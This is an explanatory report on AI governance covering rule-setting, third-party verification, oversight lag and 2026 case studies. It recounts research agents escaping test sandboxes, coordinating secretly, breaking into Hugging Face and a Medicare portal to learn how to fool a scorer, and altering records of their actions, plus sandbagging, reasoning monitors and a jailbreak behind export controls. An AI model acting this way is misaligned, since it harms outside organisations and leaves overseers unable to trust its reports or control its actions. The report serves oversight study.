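# Who Writes the Rules for Advanced AI, Who Checks Compliance, and Whether Oversight Can Keep Pace

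## Rule-making, verification and speed: the three questions

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, contracts and company policies that limit how organisations build and release AI. Much of the current argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the few companies that train them. Legislatures have passed statutes, companies have published safety policies, and outside groups have begun to test models before release. Any system of AI governance has to settle who writes the rules, who checks that developers follow them, and how fast the rule-makers and checkers can act when models change within months.

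A rule might say, "Do not release a model that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon." Hardly anyone would object to it, but it leaves open what counts as "substantial." A model that explains a textbook technique to a student gives some help, though less than one that works out why an experiment failed, and somebody has to decide where to draw the line. Somebody also has to test a particular version of the model, with either a novice or a trained biologist using it. The result may go to a regulator, to the company's board, or to nobody outside the team that produced it. If the result is bad, someone needs the power to stop the release, and if using that power takes a year, the model stays on the market for that year.

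Agreement on a general rule can break down over the details. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the United States needed an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Nine days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), he warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law, explaining that "the details really matter."

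### From statute to company policy

Rule-setting means deciding what a developer must or must not do, and the rule-setter is the body that decides. The weapons rule could have five rule-setters.

- A legislature passes a statute that contains the ban and the penalty.
- A government agency, using powers that the statute grants, issues a rule that says what counts as substantial help: for instance, a stated rise in a novice's chance of completing certain laboratory steps.
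- A standards body writes a technical standard for the test, with the number of participants, the tasks and the time allowed.
- Regulators, companies and outside experts draw up a code of practice, which describes the measures a regulator will ordinarily accept as compliance.
- The company writes its own policy, which names the model versions to test, the score that halts a release and the executive who decides.

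Some of these layers may be missing. If the agency issues no rule and nobody writes a standard, the company is left to define "substantial" itself, and its threshold determines in practice what the legislature has banned.

There is a respectable case for leaving the last layer to developers, whose staff know the models and who can revise a threshold in days. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued in 2023 that nobody in government could get AI oversight right and that he would rather have the companies "define reasonable boundaries". Brookings responded by pointing to online platforms, which wrote their own rules for two decades while privacy violations and misinformation spread. That record is a fair guide to the incentives, but it is a weaker answer to Schmidt's point about expertise, which a government can address only by hiring or borrowing experts. Moving the decision to an agency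 also has a drawback, since a licence tends to protect the firms that already hold one by making newcomers pay to enter.

The layers also cover different dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compared company policies with two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. All of them fully covered information security risks, such as the theft of a model. Only the EU code fully covered deliberate misuse, the category that includes the weapons rule. The company policies and the EU code partly covered harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, while the state laws did not cover them at all.

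### Why the developer knows more

Laws usually define a frontier model by its training compute, the amount of calculation used to build it. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define it by performance, as a general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, because capability is more directly related to risk. Under either definition, the developer has far more access and information than anyone who wants to check it. It holds the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. It also has the training records, the reports of misuse, the versions without safeguards and any models it runs only in-house. An outsider with an ordinary account sees only the finished product's answers.

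Brundage and colleagues expect private information to matter more over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers, and they may publish less about safeguards so that criminals cannot study them. Models may also strategically underperform on tests, which makes their visible answers a poorer guide to their abilities. But developers may still miss problems, even if they know more than outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, have found problems before release that developers then fixed.

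### Who does the checking

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Verifiers are usually classified by their relation to the product. A first-party check is done by the developer, even when a separate internal audit department carries it out. A second-party check is done by a customer or partner, such as a hospital group that tests a model before buying it. A third-party check is done by a body that neither makes nor buys the product.

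Some verifiers don't fit these labels neatly. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have assessed the safety of each other's models. Each is an outsider to the other, but a competitor has a motive to be harsh, and also a motive to be lenient if its own models will be assessed next. The label "third-party" is therefore weak evidence of independence, which is the degree to which the firm being checked does not control the verifier's selection, pay, access and right to publish, each of which can be tested separately.

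**Who selects the verifier?** A company that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one, which Brundage and colleagues report has caused repeated problems in other industries. When they surveyed frontier AI at the end of 2025, participation was still voluntary and evaluators depended on developers' goodwill.

Paying an auditor a fee that does not depend on the result helps, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor might struggle to stay below those thresholds.

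**What access does the verifier get?** Most outside evaluators have had "black-box" access, which means they can send the model questions and read its answers. "White-box" access includes the model's weights and other internals, and "grey-box" access falls between the two. Verifiers also need organisational records, because questioning a model cannot show whether an executive overruled the safety team.

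**Who may publish?** Developers have substantially influenced the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on private information, and some have not named the evaluators they used. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a full report on the weapons test could help someone make a weapon. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the complete report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, and publishing a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

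In practice, verifiers with more access to a company's systems often have less independence. A university team using a public account can publish whatever it likes but sees little. An evaluator with internal access sees far more, but usually works under a confidential contract that the company helped write.

Access also determines how much confidence a clean result justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express that confidence, and they call their cost estimates for the levels very uncertain.

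| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with continuous access; possibly several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring system itself |
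| AAL-4 | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks did not know |

They placed the best existing practice at AAL-1, where the auditor still takes much of what the company says on trust. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible in January 2026, but they thought both could become feasible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

### Following the rule and being safe

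Suppose the company's policy halts a release when novices who use the model complete 30% more laboratory steps than novices without it, and the test shows 25%. An auditor can repeat the test, confirm the figure and truthfully report that the company followed its policy. The model could still be unsafe if the 30% limit was too high, the volunteers did not resemble real attackers, or the testers did not work hard enough to draw out what the model can do.

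Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and also to hold the company to laws, standards and good practice. Verification alone means little if the claims are trivial, as when a company says only that it thought about safety before release. They concede, however, that no accepted set of criteria is yet detailed enough for auditors to use. Financial auditors have long faced a version of this problem. The public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, but the auditors' mandate is more modest, and the profession calls the difference the "expectations gap".

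A compliance check is easier to repeat and to defend in court than a safety judgement, but a safety judgement comes closer to what the public wants to know. It also leaves more to the assessor's discretion. If the statute and the standard are both vague, the assessor who decides what "substantial" means is in effect setting the rule.

### Counting the delay

Oversight lag is the time from a change in AI systems or their risks to an enforced response. It has four components:

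oversight lag = detection + rule-making + checking + enforcement

For the weapons rule, detection ends when someone with influence learns that models have started giving dangerous help. Rule-making ends when a binding requirement takes effect, checking ends when a verifier has a result, and enforcement ends when the developer withdraws or changes the model.

In an invented example where detection takes four months, rule-making 24, checking three and enforcement five, the total lag is 36 months. Halving the checking time would save only six weeks. If an existing rule already covers the new danger, no rule-making is needed and the lag falls to a year. The steps can overlap, as when an agency drafts a rule while evidence is still coming in, so the sum is an upper limit. The quickest way to shorten rule-making is to put the thresholds in a document that can be amended quickly, but the easiest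 document to amend is usually the company's own policy, which leaves the company in control of the rule.

Detection has often come through disaster. The United States made approval before sale mandatory for medicines only after sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937. The later components can stall because agencies lack legal powers. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, cites the policy researcher Alex Engler, who found that many agencies lacked the authority to make firms keep their models and documentation, or to subpoena those records. Without these powers, an agency may have no way to find out who has broken even a good rule.

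Compliance also has to be checked repeatedly because developers often change their systems. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose certificates that expire automatically when the model or its safeguards change materially, but nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

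Concern about controlling technology too late is much older than frontier AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires knowing what they are and being able to change the technology, which are seldom possible at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but its harms are unknown. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge gave the example of the motor car, whose design could easily have been changed in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but too much else had come to depend on the car for it to be changed easily.

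The weapons rule poses the same problem. Before release, a developer can withhold a model fairly easily, but must decide using evidence from volunteers and simulated tasks. After release the evidence improves, but the model is harder to withdraw because customers have built products on it. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may hold a copy, and the developer can't recall them.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at small cost. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and someone must decide how much to spend on it at the stage when, on Collingridge's own account, nobody can predict what the mistakes will cost. Croy's solution was to treat foresight as a matter of degree. That seems right for AI, where testing before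 release gives some warning, though imperfect.

History also counts against the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, cites civil aviation and nuclear power as complex technologies with well-managed risks. It attributes this to redundant safety systems and the small number of competent organisations that run the facilities. Among the hard cases it lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". Frontier AI partly resembles both groups, because it has few producers but almost unlimited uses. The best point to control it would then be at the developer, before release, which is also when outsiders know least about it.

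The "pacing problem" is the complaint that technology develops faster than the law and oversight meant to govern it. The phrase is the subtitle of Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Marchant's chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), describes technology as accelerating while legislation is gridlocked, regulation has ossified and courts move at a glacial pace, which leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. This is a broad generalisation, as an emergency order or a court injunction can take effect in days. The complaint is also distinct from Collingridge's. A parliament able to legislate in a week would have no pacing problem, but it still would not know what to write about a danger that nobody had yet observed. Better testing helps with that ignorance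 but does not speed up legislation.

### Why these eight cases

The eight cases that follow differ in who writes the rules, who checks compliance and who has the power to act. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tested what companies can learn by checking themselves. The US executive's emergency orders and voluntary accord show how fast a government can move without a new statute, and what force the resulting measures have. The EU's AI Act combines most of the layers of rule-setting, so it is the best case for tracing a requirement from law to enforcement. The laws of California, New York and Illinois show how much a statute can leave to a company's own safety framework.

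AI is too new to show what happens over many years when firms pay or employ their own inspectors, so the evidence comes from older industries, in the cases of Gujarat's factories and the Boeing 737 MAX. Two proposals try to change the relationship between firms and inspectors. The FRONTIER Act would use licensed private verifiers, and the other proposal is a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. The last case is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. They are the most direct attempt to close the gap in knowledge, but they depend heavily on the firm that lets them in.

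## Companies checking themselves: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, called a capability threshold, and lists the safeguards it intends to have ready when a model reaches that threshold. The company then tests its own models and decides whether they have crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

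The April 2025 version of OpenAI's plan, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it covers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the models and their safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. OpenAI calls this oversight independent, but a committee of the organisation's own board is still a first-party check.

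Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which grew stricter as models became more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures fell behind.

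### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic commits only to the first. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

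The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry widens as models get more dangerous. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons. For these, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections, and it expects to meet its own recommendation. Another threshold covers models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. For those, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even attackers backed by the strongest states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do security research, keep fuller logs of its development work, and produce reports that outsiders review. It says that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

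Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive defended the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Withdrawing a promise openly has some merit if the company no longer expects to keep it. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals did not, had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge before the pledge had put it at a disadvantage. A commitment to stop is most useful when competition makes stopping difficult, and Anthropic now says it may not be able to stop under those conditions.

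Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May, 91 days after version 3.0, according to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026). The first revision clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The second strengthened an outside check by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The third changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

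An earlier revision shows why outsiders find such changes hard to judge. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. In the same revision it extended the interval between tests to six months, explaining that rushing makes the tests worse. That may well be right, but Anthropic could make the change without having to convince a regulator, as a regulated company would.

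### What OpenAI knew, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. It used an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model now on public sale, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models worked as agents, with each copy using software tools to pursue its task on its own. Many of these agents escaped their isolated test environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

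The company had several warnings before the breach. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
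| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocks out an internal software service | Security staff find that agents had taken control of the service, and they repair it; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by AI agents | OpenAI contacts it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's systems | An alert leads to an investigation |
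| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public learns whose agents they were |

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the company had detected the intrusion, removed the intruder and reported the matter to law enforcement, but did not yet know which model was behind the attack. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they got in. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents nine days after the first entry and told the public a day later.

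OpenAI might have taken longer to discover that it was responsible if the agents had not also attacked its own systems. The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, which was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company to have them revoked. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that the credentials had already been revoked, which Willison (2026) picks out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

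The delay is longer if measured from the warnings. OpenAI took 23 days from the June alert to recognise what its agents had done, and about eight weeks from the team's observation in late May. Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI could have repaired the weakness and restarted, as it did in July. OpenAI needed someone to realise that agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions. The team had seen this in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance.

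OpenAI published two accounts of these warnings on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have". In the summary, OpenAI concedes a failure of judgement, which seems the fairer reading of the June decision.

OpenAI already had systems that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. It ran them on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations in which the breach began. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from this incident, so this incident is an easy test for them.

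Once OpenAI understood the problem, it acted quickly. It stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and had reportedly shut down all work on that family of research models by 23 July, though staff found one more version still running and closed it on 29 July. It also changed the rule for severe alerts. In June, the on-call staff had needed a reason to stop the test. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being called that the alarm is false.

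### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI asked two outside groups to examine how the agents had behaved: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but after they raised questions and pointed out gaps, it invited them back and gave them more data.

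According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data and wait for the company to provide it.

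They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. These agents quickly found out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would check their methods. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

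This differs from the simplest explanation, that the agents were looking for an answer key. OpenAI still listed the search for solutions as a primary driver, but it also described the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. The outside account adds support for the more worrying explanation, since some agents were also working on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations it found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler tampering.

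The investigation revealed little about OpenAI itself. It covered seven agreed questions about the models, their instructions and their conduct, including one OpenAI had added on whether the design of the ExploitGym test had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned remedies. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators therefore did not examine why staff had let the test continue in June, the most important question for judging whether a company can check itself.

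Even within those limits, three people could not read so much material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes, sometimes described malicious acts too charitably, and produced over a thousand pages of analysis that were hard to check. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the agents but was not confident that it would have detected any.

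The investigators were independent of OpenAI in some ways but not others. OpenAI chose them and defined the period they would study. METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. However, METR could publish the terms of the arrangement and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR said OpenAI had not, except where noted.

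The investigators wrote in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. The effect did not depend on any improper pressure from OpenAI, and the investigators stood by their conclusions.

One reader, commenting on the forum LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and wanted the law to require it if companies would not grant it. The criticism of the terms is fair, although the visits produced far more evidence than outsiders would otherwise have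 had. A narrow inquiry is also faster. METR acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes in training and the likely effect of the remedies, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Journalists and prosecutors have pursued some of the remaining questions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR reported their gist, that an agent would fail if it used any method other than the intended one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the reports, and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. A subpoena can compel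 the company to produce records about its own decisions, which METR could only request.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to discover and report a second case. Its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
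|---|---|---|
| From first access to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| From discovery to telling the victim | Same day | 10 to 40 days |
| From first access to telling the victim | 9 days | 84 days |

The figures are ranges because the discovery could have happened at any point in August. Detection accounts for most of the delay, but even on the most favourable dates OpenAI took ten days after the discovery to tell the government. It may have spent some of that time confirming what had happened. Meanwhile, OpenAI had not warned the people responsible for the portal to check their records or change their credentials.

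The outside investigation could not have filled this gap. OpenAI had set its starting date at 26 June, eight days after the agents reached the Medicare portal, and had ruled out examining whether the agents had attacked targets other than Hugging Face. Even if METR's conclusions about Hugging Face are sound, they give the public no assurance about other incidents.

Axios reported that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release. This suggests a weakness in how developers were testing capable agents more than carelessness at one company.

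### Pauses and a shelved release

Both companies have also slowed their own work. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It moved staff to security and safety work and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research as significant. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

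OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. The August restart may have been unrelated to the September incident, but OpenAI alone had decided that its new controls were good enough to resume, and it paused again about three weeks later.

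Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is the best evidence in favour of self-regulation, because the company found a problem before release and gave up a launch over it. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI published the test results and the score that would have allowed the release, so that others could tell whether a later version had improved.

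These decisions complicate the case for binding pledges. Anthropic paused some of its training six months after it had dropped its promise to pause, so a company may stop without having promised to. But both companies had unusually strong reasons to stop. The agents had attacked real organisations, and at OpenAI they had also broken into the company's own infrastructure, which gave OpenAI commercial and legal reasons to act as well as a concern for public safety. Nobody yet knows whether either company would pause for long, and let a competitor move ahead, because of a danger that had not harmed anyone.

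### What a company can credibly promise

A company can make a believable promise about actions that outsiders can observe. If Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, anyone can see whether the report appears. Readers can also see when it has weakened a rule, because it keeps a public record of past versions of its rules. Both practices make a bad decision harder to hide, though they do not prevent the company from making one.

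Promises that depend on judgement are weaker, because the company decides which safeguards are "adequate" and knows what a delay would cost. Even an honest company may find the decision hard. Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling out that it had was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. An outside body with the power to overrule the company would face the same uncertainty, but would not lose revenue by being cautious.

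A developer can report only the incidents it notices, but it can promise to monitor all its internal tests, to tell victims within a fixed number of days of discovering an incident, and to let someone else confirm that it has done so. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, but it set this requirement itself and can relax it. State laws on incident reporting impose some of these duties in a form that companies cannot revise. Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators, who might see a warning like that of 27 June in time to act if they had access to internal tests.

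## Emergency orders and a voluntary accord: the US executive in 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which limit what American companies may send abroad, to take a frontier model off the market three days after its release. It did this without passing a law or publishing a rule, and withdrew the controls 18 days later. By the end of September the White House had turned to a voluntary accord with AI companies.

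Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. In it he asked for a month's access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

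The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic gave the government a preview of the model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Anthropic says its staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to bypass Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

### Eighteen days under export controls

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

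The letter gave no details of the security concern. The government's side became public mainly through David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) summarises his account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that bypasses a model's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

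Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a press report based on accounts from anonymous officials, says that before the order Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had tense calls with officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The calls fit Sacks's claim that the government tried persuasion first, but they do not show how serious the weakness was.

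On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential order notifying one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately, to export a particular item. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein writes that nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

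Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and parts of its legal basis looked weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the restriction covered foreign nationals from every country, and the letter identified no military-intelligence use. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

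A more basic question was whether a person who uses a model receives an export at all. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The bureau had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

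Commerce could reply that a foreign competitor might collect huge numbers of a model's answers and use them to train an imitation, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has complained about. In response, Harvard Law Review compares models to ordinary software. The rule on releases to foreigners excludes programs in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from that form to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model a controlled release.

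Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible, because some of a model's answers might contain information that export law controls. That argument is stronger for blocking particular answers than for banning all foreign use. He also points out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted whether existing law covered it.

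The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order seven days later, so a judge had very little time to rule while it was in force.

### Who tested the evidence

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended, describes three sets of tests.

| Tester | What it tested | Result, as Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|
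| Amazon researchers | Whether they could bypass Fable 5's safeguards | The model identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them |
| Anthropic | Whether other models could do the same | Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested, at least eight, could produce the exploit |
| CAISI | Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them | The safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" |

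Amazon's report deserves some weight because Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had little obvious reason to exaggerate a fault. Anthropic's comparison addresses the specific demonstration well, since withdrawing Fable 5 does little good if attackers can get the same help from models already on sale. It is less convincing on whether the same technique might have obtained more help from a stronger model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5.

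CAISI's verdict supports Anthropic, and if it also applied to the old safeguards, the government's own testers did not share the alarm behind the order. But the verdict was reported in Anthropic's announcement, which describes a settlement that the company had an incentive to present favorably. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that AI policy needed independent testing, not just companies' blog posts about their own tests.

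Most of the checking that Anthropic describes also took place after enforcement began on 12 June, during the following two weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). CAISI belongs to the same department that sent the letter, so the government had a tester available and could have asked for its findings first.

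### What each side conceded

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the technique Amazon had found. It says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised four things:

- earlier government access to its most capable models in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
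- rapid notice to the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Some of this built on cooperation that was nearly two years old. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* nevertheless reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement completely after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In return, the government gained more access and a fix for one weakness.

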